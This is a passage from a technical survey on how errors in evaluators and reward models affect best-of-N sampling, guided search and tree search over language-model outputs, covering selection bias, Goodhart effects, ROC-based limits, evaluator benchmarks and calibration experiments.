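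A large log-error can be harmless for some algorithms. Suppose an evaluator is exact except that it halves the score of every unfinished prefix once for each step in the prefix. This flaw doesn't affect particle methods, because all particles have the same length at each step and normalising the weights cancels the common factor. VGB compares prefixes of different lengths, so it would backtrack two times out of three and take exponentially long to finish an output. As in classical search, errors that follow a consistent pattern can be much less damaging than scattered ones, but which patterns are harmless depends on the algorithm.

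A relative error in the number of remaining draws, n, is at the other end of the scale. The permitted error grows in proportion to the distance, and the amount of search grows exponentially with it. The same happens with relative error in classical search, but the two cases match partly in form only, because n and −log V* are different distances. On a path of k steps, each with probability p, n is k/p and −ln V* is k·ln(1/p). For p = 0.5 these are 2k and 0.69k, and for p = 0.01 they are 100k and 4.6k.

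The lower bound of Azarmehr and colleagues also needs a base model that can undo its own steps, as in Pohl's model. If the base model could only append text, an evaluator with a bounded relative error would have to identify every dead end.

Pearl's result resembles the bound for VGB in form, but it concerns the average computation needed to find a single goal when errors are independent. The bound for VGB concerns sampling and holds even if an adversary chooses every error. The constants in the two exponents come from unrelated arguments, so the shared scale shows how computation grows with T but cannot be used to predict which method would be faster on a given problem.

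## Statistical arguments: when choosing the top score selects errors

Most of the preceding bounds assume exact final scores. When scores contain errors, a larger search has more chances to find an overrated output and return it. Whether the returned output gets worse depends on how the errors relate to output quality.

### The bias of the maximum

Suppose n candidates are equally good, and each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A single score is correct on average, but the highest of n scores is too high by about σ√(2 ln n) when n is large.

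To derive the bound, let m be the mean of the largest error and t any positive number. Because the exponential function curves upwards, exp(tm) is at most the mean of exp(t × largest error). That mean is at most the sum of the means of exp(t × error) over all n errors, which is n·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives m ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

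The true mean is somewhat lower than this bound. For 10 candidates it is 1.54σ against a bound of 2.15σ, for 100 it is 2.51σ against 3.03σ, and for 1,000 it is 3.24σ against 3.72σ.

A tree of depth d with b branches per node has b^d complete outputs, so the bias is at most σ√(2d ln b). For b = 4 and d = 20, that is 7.4σ. If the final score is a sum of d step scores, each with an independent error of standard deviation s, then σ = s√d and the bound becomes s·d·√(2 ln b), or about 1.18s per step in a binary tree. The bound does not require candidates to be independent, so it also holds for outputs that share a prefix and therefore some errors. A search that scores only part of the tree has a smaller bias.

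### A biased score can still pick the best answer

Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 scores then averages 4.58, half from quality and half from error. The score overstates the chosen candidate's quality by 2.29, but the candidate is still 2.29 standard deviations better than a random one.

If the evaluator's errors are independent and have the same distribution at every level of quality, the top-scoring candidate is on average at least as good as a random one, whatever that distribution is. Improving a candidate without changing its error never lowers its chance of scoring highest, so good candidates score highest at least as often as bad ones.

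With normal errors, the choice also improves as n grows if a fixed share of the candidates is right. Suppose 20 per cent are right, and right answers score σ higher than wrong ones on average. The odds that an answer is right then rise exponentially with its score. The best of 100 candidates is right 74 per cent of the time, and the best of 1,000 is right 87 per cent of the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) proves that accuracy tends to 100 per cent in this case. But ten times as many candidates only halve the failure rate. With an exact check, choosing from 100 candidates would fail about once in five billion attempts.

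*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that exactly one candidate is right, however large n is. Selection then raises the top score among the n − 1 wrong candidates by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) but does not raise the right one's score, and the paper derives a maximum useful beam width from this difference. Accuracy falls with n in this model, but only because every added candidate is wrong. If the right answer has a lead of 2σ over 99 wrong ones, the bias of 2.5σ exceeds that lead, but the right answer still gets the top score 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a random pick.

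The bias can distort comparisons between groups of different sizes. The top score exceeds average quality by 1.54σ in a branch of 10 candidates and by 3.24σ in a branch of 1,000. The search will usually choose the larger branch even if every candidate in the smaller one is better by σ.

### Heavy tails and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Mathematical versions of the law depend on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly the probability of an extreme error falls as the error gets larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

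*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as the sum of quality and an independent error, and studies the candidates that score above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of these candidates approaches the average for all candidates, because an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality rises without limit.

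*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that when quality is limited to a range from 0 to 1 and errors are exponentially distributed, expected quality levels off as selection becomes stricter. With heavier-tailed power-law errors, expected quality rises at first and then falls back to the unselected average. The paper estimates that keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality over all candidates. By this estimate, a correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping only the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require 0.99995.

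In these models, errors are independent of quality, so the selected candidate's quality falls at worst to that of a random candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which it falls without limit. In that case, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but their tails are thicker for worse candidates, so checking the mean and variance would not reveal the problem.

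Selecting high scores can also do harm without heavy tails if error and quality are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study quality and error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates scoring above a high threshold m, expected quality is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This is positive whenever quality varies more than error, as they assume. Otherwise it can be negative, for example −m/4 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. But such an evaluator ranks worse candidates higher on average, so a test on pairs of answers would detect the problem.

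Kwa and colleagues found that the scores one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 language model outputs were approximately normally distributed. This suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed, but they did not measure the errors themselves, and they expect real errors to depend on output quality.

### Wrong answers with a wider spread

The most relevant kind of dependence for best-of-N sampling is a difference in spread between the scores of right and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues analyse the case in which both sets of scores are normally distributed, right answers score higher on average, and wrong answers' scores vary more. As N grows, accuracy rises at first because of the difference in averages, then falls toward zero because the highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers.

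The turning point is roughly the number of candidates, n, at which the top wrong score catches up with the top right score. If D is the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers, and σ_r and σ_w are the standard deviations of those scores, the turning point is about n = exp(D²/(2(σ_w − σ_r)²)). With D = 1 and σ_r = 1, this gives about 7 candidates for σ_w = 1.5, 3,000 for σ_w = 1.25, and 5 × 10^21 for σ_w = 1.1. A slight difference in spread is therefore harmless at any practical n.

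Whether choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates is more accurate than taking a single candidate depends only on how often a right answer outscores a wrong one. Developers commonly report this pairwise accuracy for reward models, but it does not measure the extreme scores that decide the outcome when there are many candidates.

In the example with σ_w = 1.5, the highest-scoring answers are not the most likely to be right. Suppose 20 per cent of candidates are right and the wrong ones score 0 on average. An answer with a score of 1.8 then has a 36 per cent chance of being right, while an answer with a score of 5 has only a 3 per cent chance. A program given the score distributions for both right and wrong answers could favour scores near 1.8.

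Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 outputs for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger variance. They take this as evidence that harmful selection may be frequent. However, variance reflects both tails, so it can be large because of obviously bad answers with very low scores, which are never selected.

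### The ceiling set by false positives

Many evaluators only accept or reject. Suppose 20 per cent of candidates are right, and the evaluator accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 18 right answers and 4 wrong ones on average, so about 82 per cent of accepted answers are right. If only 1 per cent of candidates are right, the same evaluator accepts an average of 0.9 right answers and 4.95 wrong ones per 100, so only about 15 per cent of accepted answers are right. More sampling makes the evaluator more likely to accept something, but it does not make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

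A test that draws few samples can miss the ceiling that false positives put on the success rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false positives change the success rate over N draws by at most N times the false positive rate. If an evaluator accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers, the success rate over 10 draws changes by at most one percentage point.

On a single task, the first accepted answer is equally likely to be right whether it comes on the first draw or the hundredth. Across tasks, an answer accepted after many rejections is less likely to be right, because the rejections suggest that right answers are rare. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose 20 per cent of candidates are right on half the tasks and 1 per cent on the other half, with the acceptance rates given earlier. An answer accepted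 on the first draw is then right 68 per cent of the time, but one accepted after 20 rejections is right only 21 per cent of the time, because the task is probably hard.

In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted solutions to mathematical problems and found more false positives where the model had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the number of false positives.

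The acceptances alone do not show where the ceiling is. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in language model training, no amount of feedback from the same verifier can reveal which accepted answers are wrong. Finding out requires audits, in which someone independently checks some of the accepted answers for correctness.

### The ROC curve near its origin

A program can turn an evaluator's graded scores into an accept/reject test by setting a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass, for every threshold. The strictest thresholds are near the origin. The curve's slope there, r, is how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get a top score.

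*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a share p of candidates is right, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling tends to rp/(rp + 1 − p) as N grows, where r is the slope of the evaluator's ROC curve at the origin. Rejection sampling tends to the same limit as its threshold rises. If some right answers score higher than every wrong answer, the limit is 100 per cent.

The table shows the accuracy of best-of-N sampling for the three examples. In each example, 20 per cent of candidates are right. In the middle column, the program picks at random among accepted answers, or among all answers if it accepts none.

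| Candidates | Normal scores, equal spread | Accept/reject, 90% and 5% | Normal scores, wrong answers 1.5 times as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% | 31% |
| 100 | 74% | 82% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 82% | 6% |
| Limit | 100% (infinite slope) | 82% (slope 18) | 0% (slope 0) |

Dorner and colleagues also prove that best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score never implies lower odds of being right. A larger N can therefore reduce accuracy only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be right. With a concave curve, rejection sampling is also at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws.

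By this formula, 99 per cent accuracy requires a slope of 396 if 20 per cent of candidates are right, and 9,801 if 1 per cent are. On the 20-step path where the base model gets each step right with probability 1/2, the required slope is about 100 million, and it doubles with every further step. A process evaluator can lower the required slope by raising the share of right answers among the finished candidates. But the wrong candidates that remain have already scored well as prefixes, so a final evaluator that makes the same mistakes will accept a larger share of them than of ordinary wrong outputs.

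Results at small N do not determine the limit as N grows. For any evaluator whose accuracy levels off below 100 per cent, Dorner and colleagues construct two others whose accuracy matches it as closely as desired up to any chosen N. As N increases further, the accuracy of one tends to 0 and that of the other to 100 per cent.

The formulas were tested on school mathematics problems, with one language model writing answers and others scoring them. On one question, several evaluators gave nearly identical results with up to three candidates, but their results diverged with more. Across all the problems, evaluators with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with little sampling, but differed increasingly as sampling grew. The formulas closely predicted accuracy on individual questions. However, the ROC curves came from the same 1,000 answers per question as the simulated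 selections, so the agreement checks the mathematics more than it shows how well the formulas would predict accuracy on new answers.

### What a small average error guarantees

Developers rarely know the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, but they can estimate an average error. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask what guarantees about the chosen answer follow from ε, the evaluator's root-mean-square error over the base model's outputs.

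Best-of-N sampling makes any output at most N times as probable as it is under the base model. If the evaluator's mean squared error is ε² under the base model, it is therefore at most Nε² on chosen outputs, and the average error is at most ε√N. As N grows, this bound rises, while the risk of missing good outputs falls roughly as C/N, where C is the average coverage of the target's outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the shortfall from the target's expected quality is at most of order C/N + ε√N, and that a shortfall of order ε√N does occur in some problems.

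Suppose one output in 10,000 is worthless but the evaluator gives it a score of 1, while every other output is worth 0.9 and is scored exactly. The evaluator's root-mean-square error is only 0.01. The top-scoring candidate is worthless about 0.1 per cent of the time when the search samples 10 candidates, 63 per cent of the time when it samples 10,000, and 95 per cent of the time when it samples 30,000. A candidate chosen at random would almost always be worth 0.9.

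With the best choice of N, the guaranteed shortfall is of order (Cε²)^(1/3). No method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼√(Cε²) on every problem. For C = 16 and ε = 0.001, these bounds are about 0.025 and 0.004, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Best-of-N comes close to the lower figure only under a stricter condition, which limits the coverage of every output instead of the average.

To close this gap, Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic rule that limits how much a high score can raise an output's probability:

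1. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Give each output the weight (score − λ)/β, or 0 if this is negative. The developer chooses β, and the program sets λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Draw new outputs, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If N draws produce no acceptance, return one further draw.

In the example with β = 0.1, λ is 0.8. Ordinary outputs get a weight of 1 and the worthless output gets a weight of 2, so the program returns the worthless output about twice in 10,000 attempts, however large N is. The same limit applies to an output that deserves its high score, so the rule also loses some of the benefit of rare excellent answers. A larger β makes the rule more conservative.

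With β = ε/√C, the rule's shortfall is guaranteed to be at most of order √(Cε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. When quality ranges from 0 to 1, the guarantee requires on the order of √C/ε samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and it holds for any larger number. Performance can still decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. The developer also has to choose β without knowing C or ε exactly.

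Under the lower bound, long outputs require a very accurate evaluator. If a single correct output has probability 2^(−T), then C = 2^T. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, ε must be at most 0.4/√C, which is about 0.0004 for T = 20 and 4 × 10^(−16) for T = 100.

### Deeper search in game trees

Earlier research on games found that searching deeper can make decisions worse. Game programs commonly use minimax, which scores the positions at a fixed depth and works backwards, taking the highest value on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) identified an infinite class of game trees on which deeper minimax search makes decisions more and more random.

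For example, suppose every position has two moves, a won position has exactly one winning move, and the evaluator misjudges 1 per cent of positions independently at any depth. In a lost position, both moves lose, and the position looks won if the evaluator misjudges either result, so the error rate roughly doubles. In a won position, the error rate stays about the same, because the program has to recognise the one winning move. Won and lost positions alternate along the line of best play, so the error rate doubles about every two levels and reaches 21 per cent after ten.

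In practice, deeper search usually improves play. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), the most common explanation is that nearby positions in real games depend on each other, as Nau, Pearl and others proposed in the early 1980s. If a strong position usually has several good moves, the evaluator must misjudge all of them for the search to miss the win. In the simple case where both moves win in every won position, searching two levels deep reduces the error rate from 1 per cent to below 0.05 per cent.

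*Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) offers another explanation. In a model where positions have real-number values instead of just wins and losses, modeling the evaluator's error appropriately is enough to remove the effect. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues still called the relative influence of the various factors a long-standing open question.

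Search over language model outputs has no opponent, so errors do not grow through alternating turns, but deeper search can still harm decisions. *Thinking Too Much* investigates this effect in route-finding on maps from commercial computer games. Looking d steps ahead replaces each move's single score with the best of up to b^d scores, which adds the upward bias of taking a maximum to every move's score. The bias cancels if all moves lead to the same number of candidates with similar errors. Otherwise, lookahead favours moves with more candidates or noisier scores, and improves the choice only if the deeper scores are accurate enough to compensate.

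## Measurements of how accurate evaluators are

The proofs for guided sampling require a process evaluator whose log-error grows no faster than log T. Standard benchmarks test how well an evaluator finds wrong steps in finished solutions, not how large its log-error is. A few studies come closer to measuring log-error by comparing an evaluator's scores with the success rates of sampled completions. They find that evaluators overestimate the chance of success, especially on hard problems, but they do not report log-error either.

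### How developers train process evaluators

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three sources of training labels: human annotators, sampled completions and automated judges. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. An automated judge is a language model that marks the steps instead. Developers can train a smaller evaluator on its marks or use the judge directly during the search.

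Labels from sampled completions require no judgement about individual steps. *FunPRM* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the base model completes a prefix several times and the label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. This fraction estimates V*.

A right-or-wrong mark for a step does not measure V*. The first step of a hard proof can be right even if the base model almost never finishes the proof, in which case V* is close to 0. V* can also be high after a wrong step, because the base model can notice the mistake and still reach the right answer. V* also depends on the base model, while whether a step is right does not depend on who wrote it.

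Training on completions doesn't guarantee a small log-error either. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use labels from 16 completions per prefix. If V* is 0.01, all 16 completions fail 85 per cent of the time, which makes the label 0. Otherwise the label is at least 1/16, more than six times too high. Li and colleagues therefore train their evaluator to predict the number of successes and how reliable that prediction is.

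The training objective also matters. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the common approach as minimising the squared difference between the score and the outcome. This penalises a score of 0.03 where V* is 0.01 as much as a score of 0.52 where V* is 0.50, although the first is off by a factor of 3 and the second by 4 per cent.

### Benchmarks and current scores

ProcessBench, the most common benchmark, contains step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems from school to olympiad level. The evaluator has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the evaluator's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026), so an evaluator that accepts every solution scores 0.

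PRMBench tests evaluators on every step, but its errors are artificial, because a language model inserted them into correct solutions. According to *SPRM* (2026), the benchmark covers redundant steps, factual and logical errors, and traps in the conditions of a problem.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from natural errors. Experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Among other successors, *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and science. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools and includes a neutral label for exploratory steps that neither help nor harm.

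The table combines F1 scores from Pandit and colleagues and from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). Both columns give scores for finding the first error.

| Evaluator | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted as a judge | – | 69.7 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 87.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained evaluator | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| GPRM-14B, trained evaluator | 75.8 | – |
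| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B, trained evaluator | 31.5 | – |

GPRM-14B has the highest PRMBench score that Zhang and colleagues list, 74.6. The strongest judges in their table date from 2024 and 2025, so a current model would probably score higher.

Pandit and colleagues also report the average of the two accuracies, so we can calculate both from that average and the F1 score. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy is about 98 per cent on correct solutions and 1 per cent on solutions with an error. Weak judges generally fail this way, by accepting nearly every step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds the same tendency in trained evaluators and attributes it partly to their training data, which has more correct steps than incorrect ones because even failed solutions usually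 start with correct steps.

These tests also give the evaluator more information than it has during a search. A judge on ProcessBench sees the whole solution, including steps that may expose an earlier mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that letting their evaluator, GPRM, read the later steps reduced the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error from 37.6 to 15.7 per cent. Because GPRM relies on these later steps, a search must complete an unfinished output before GPRM can score it.

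### What an F1 score leaves out

An F1 score depends only on which steps fall below a threshold. For evaluators with graded scores, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) chooses the threshold that gives the highest F1 on one part of ProcessBench, which discards the scale of the scores. Suppose one evaluator returns V* exactly and another returns the cube of V*. With a suitable threshold for each, the two get the same F1, but where V* is 0.01, the second evaluator's score is too low by a factor of 10,000.

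F1 doesn't measure ranking at branch points either. A search has to choose between several next steps from the same prefix, and often all of them are correct. Two correct steps get the same benchmark label even if one leads to success 60 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the difference matters, from comparing their evaluator with a standard one on mathematics problems with images. With one underlying model, both evaluators scored 61.90 on finding wrong steps, but theirs was 1.29 percentage points more accurate at choosing among 16 solutions. With another, theirs was slightly worse at finding wrong steps (60.97 against 61.54) but 3.37 points more accurate at choosing. Part of the gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalises steps with unreliable scores. Because the evaluators ranked finished solutions, the experiment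 tests ranking at branch points only indirectly.

Finally, F1 gives every mistake the same weight, while a large search mostly encounters the mistakes with the highest scores. On the path of 20 steps, an evaluator that gives full marks to one wrong output in a thousand is nearly useless without an exact final check. If an evaluator gives full marks to one wrong step in a thousand, there is a 46 per cent chance that it gives full marks to none of the 780 wrong steps in Hard2Verify. An evaluator that gives full marks to none of the 780 could still have a true rate as high as 0.38 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

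GPT-5's results on individual steps imply that it is about 94 per cent accurate on one kind of step, correct or wrong, and about 79 per cent accurate on the other. If the lower figure is for wrong steps, as it is for weaker judges, GPT-5 accepts about one wrong step in five. These figures give only one point on its ROC curve, but the limit of best-of-N sampling depends on the curve's slope at the origin.

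### Errors that cluster

The same results show that GPT-5's errors are not independent. Hard2Verify solutions average about nine steps. If GPT-5 accepted each correct step independently with probability 94 per cent, it would accept every step in 59 per cent of fully correct nine-step solutions, but its results on whole solutions imply a rate of at least 86 per cent. Its wrong rejections must therefore cluster in particular solutions. The classical analysis showed that such shared errors can make search much harder.

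Repeating a judgement does little to remove an evaluator's errors. When Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B judge each solution up to 16 times with little reasoning and took the majority vote, its step-level F1 score hardly changed. A single judgement with much more reasoning raised the score from 59.7 to 70.9.

The difficulty of finding errors also depends on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most errors in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and caught the most in those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote solutions. An evaluator's accuracy on a weak model's outputs may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the better outputs that a search produces.

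### Comparing scores with success rates

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, come closest to measuring what the proofs require. They took prefixes from six language models, had the model that wrote each prefix complete it eight times, and compared the success rate with the evaluator's score for the prefix. Their main evaluator was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

An evaluator's expected calibration error is the average gap between its mean score and the mean success rate in groups of prefixes with similar scores. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on the language model. On the harder problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51, and nearly all of it came from overestimating the success rate.

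The error of 0.24 is large for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves only 0.42 per cent of the AIME problems in one attempt. The average V* of its prefixes should be about as low, so the evaluator's average score must have been more than 50 times too high. After Park and colleagues retrained the evaluator on measured success rates, the calibration error for this model fell to 0.0041. But an evaluator that scored every prefix 0 would do about equally well, because calibration error measures absolute gaps and is therefore uninformative when success is rare.

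The overestimates lowered accuracy when Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem, up to 64. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the original scores were so high that the program drew barely more than one solution per problem and got 22.8 per cent right. With scores from the retrained evaluator, it drew 41 on average and got 46.2 per cent right, close to the 47.6 per cent it got by always drawing 64.

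Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking. ReasonEval-7B was better calibrated than the Qwen evaluator before any retraining, but it was much worse at choosing among 64 solutions. For a language model that solves 75.6 per cent of MATH500 in one attempt, choosing with ReasonEval reduced accuracy to 62.8 per cent, while choosing with the Qwen evaluator raised it to 86.4 per cent.

### Scores halfway through an output

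*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tests whether a reward model's score for a partial response predicts its score for the finished one. Ordinary reward models are trained only on finished responses. Nikulkov trained seven of these, and they picked the preferred of two full responses 84 to 94 per cent of the time. Given only the first half of each response, they picked correctly 48 to 60 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

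Nikulkov then added a training penalty for scores that differ from the next score or the final one. Accuracy on half responses rose to between 58 and 89 per cent, with the largest models doing best, and accuracy on full responses hardly changed. The remaining errors shrink as the prefix gets longer but do not disappear.

The published figures also allow a rough check of consistency from token to token. A consistent evaluator's successive score changes are uncorrelated, so if they are about equally large throughout a 200-token response, the average squared distance to the final score should be about 100 times the average squared change per token. The ratio is 2.5 for the ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, so its scores mostly fluctuate in ways unrelated to the outcome. The penalty raises the ratio to about 10.

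### The cost of estimating V*

If a prefix has true value V*, the number of successes in n independent completions has variance nV*(1 − V*). The estimated success rate therefore has a relative standard error of √((1 − V*)/(nV*)). To reduce this error to r, a developer needs n = (1 − V*)/(V*r²) completions.

| V* | Completions for a 10 per cent standard error | Standard error with 8 completions | Chance that all 8 fail |
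|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 900 | 106% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 352% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 1,117% | 99% |

Accurate measurement therefore takes the most tokens where success is rare, which is where search is most useful. At 512 tokens per completion, the solution length that *SPRM* assumes in its cost estimates, measuring one prefix with a V* of 0.01 takes about 5 million tokens, and a thousand take 5 billion.

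A less precise estimate is often good enough, because VGB tolerates errors of a small constant factor. A developer mainly needs to know whether scores are off by a factor of 2 or a factor of 100. Estimating V* with a 50 per cent standard error takes 396 completions when V* is 0.01, and the number still grows in proportion to 1/V*.

Importance sampling can reduce the computation further. The program uses the evaluator to guide the completions, then weights each result to correct for the guidance. With a perfect evaluator and exact final scores, a single weighted completion gives V* exactly. But if the evaluator gives very low scores to a good route, the guided completions will rarely take it, and the estimate will usually be too low without any sign of a problem. Ordinary completions are therefore safer for testing an evaluator whose errors are unknown.

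### A procedure for measuring log-error and Bellman error

A developer with an exact final check could measure both errors as follows:

1. Fix the base model, its sampling settings and the step size, since the results depend on them.
2. Collect prefixes of every length from ordinary outputs, from correct outputs, and from the prefixes that the search chose to extend. The correct outputs matter because the average-error theorem for VGB averages over the target distribution.
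3. Score each prefix without showing the evaluator any later text.
4. Complete each prefix with the base model until 25 completions succeed, or stop after 10,000. With 25 successes, the relative standard error is at most about 20 per cent, however small V* is.
5. Calculate the log-error. If a prefix scores 0.30 and 25 of 250 completions succeed, the estimate of V* is 0.10 and the log-error is ln 3, or 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.19.
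6. For the Bellman error, draw 100 next steps from the base model at each prefix and average their scores. If the prefix scores 0.30 and the average is 0.27, the ratio is 1.11 and the error is 11 per cent. At the last step, use the exact final scores in the average.
7. At some prefixes, also estimate V* for several of the next steps, and count how often the step with the higher score has the higher V*.

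Step 6 takes much less compute than step 4 because it needs completions only at the end. Noise in the estimates inflates the log-error, so even a perfect evaluator would have an average log-error of about 0.16 with 25 successes per prefix.

The developer should report both errors by prefix length and repeat the measurement for tasks with different horizons T, because tractability depends on how the errors grow with T. The developer should also separately examine the largest errors and the scores of prefixes for which every completion failed. If all 10,000 completions fail, V* is below 0.0003 with 95 per cent confidence, but no number of failures can prove that a prefix is a dead end.

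A sample of prefixes also cannot establish a bound that holds at every prefix. If a thousand random prefixes contain no large error, up to 0.3 per cent of all prefixes could still have one, at 95 per cent confidence. A search that scores 100,000 prefixes from the same distribution could then encounter 300 with large errors, and it would favour those that the evaluator overrates. The errors in the hidden-string constructions of Rohatgi and colleagues are even harder to detect, because they are so rare in the sampled distributions that a test of any practical size would probably miss them.

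## Experiments that vary the evaluator's accuracy

An experiment can show how much an evaluator's errors harm a search by changing the evaluator while keeping the task and the base model the same. A measured error rate does not show this. Some researchers corrupt exact scores at a chosen rate, while others swap evaluators or vary their training.

### Exact scores, flipped at random

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, set the evaluator's error rate directly. The 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama wrote database queries for 700 questions from two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for 500 school mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues used the correct results to compute a true score s between 0 and 1 for each query or program. For each one, their simulated evaluator independently returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

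The study compared three methods. Best-of-N chose among five complete programs. Iterative correction had the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search built a program one line or clause at a time. To score each addition, it had the base model finish the program in several ways and took the highest score among them.

Best-of-N improved linearly with τ. Tree search did worse than the other two methods at every τ up to 0.8, then improved sharply and did best at 0.9. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it generated many more completions.

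The rule for combining scores probably explains part of this threshold. When a search keeps the highest of several scores, one false high score makes a bad line look good. If five completions are all wrong and should score 0, the probability that at least one scores 1 is 67 per cent at τ = 0.8, 41 per cent at τ = 0.9 and 5 per cent at τ = 0.99. A search that averaged the five scores would tolerate more error, so the 90 per cent threshold is specific to this procedure.

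Even at τ = 1, tree search answered only 29.3 per cent of the Bird questions correctly, against 32.7 per cent for iterative correction, though the difference was not statistically significant. In 12 of the 25 cases where only iterative correction succeeded, tree search had chosen wrongly among prefixes with equal scores. Such ties can occur early in a search, when no completion is correct yet and everything scores 0, so exact final scores cannot guide the search until it has found a good output.

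### Language models as evaluators in the same searches

Chen and colleagues then used language models as evaluators. They asked the model whether each program was correct and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the program's score. In some versions they also ran each program, rejected those that failed to run, and gave the evaluator the results of the rest. The table gives results for Spider. Pairwise accuracy is how often the evaluator scored a correct program above an incorrect one.

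| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, running programs | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned, running programs | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, running programs | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
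| Simulated, τ = 1 | – | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

Always taking the most probable next token, with no search, gave 62.3 per cent. Search with the two weakest evaluators did worse. Better evaluators helped every method, but tree search overtook best-of-N only when the evaluator was exact.

The row for 90.0 per cent can be compared with the simulated evaluator at τ = 0.9, which has the same pairwise accuracy if ties count as half right. At this level, tree search led in the simulation but not with GPT-3.5-Turbo. One difference is that the pairwise test used a fixed set of programs, while a search keeps producing new ones. Another is that the language models' errors followed patterns. For example, in half of 50 Bird pairs that CodeLlama misjudged, the query it ranked higher could not run.

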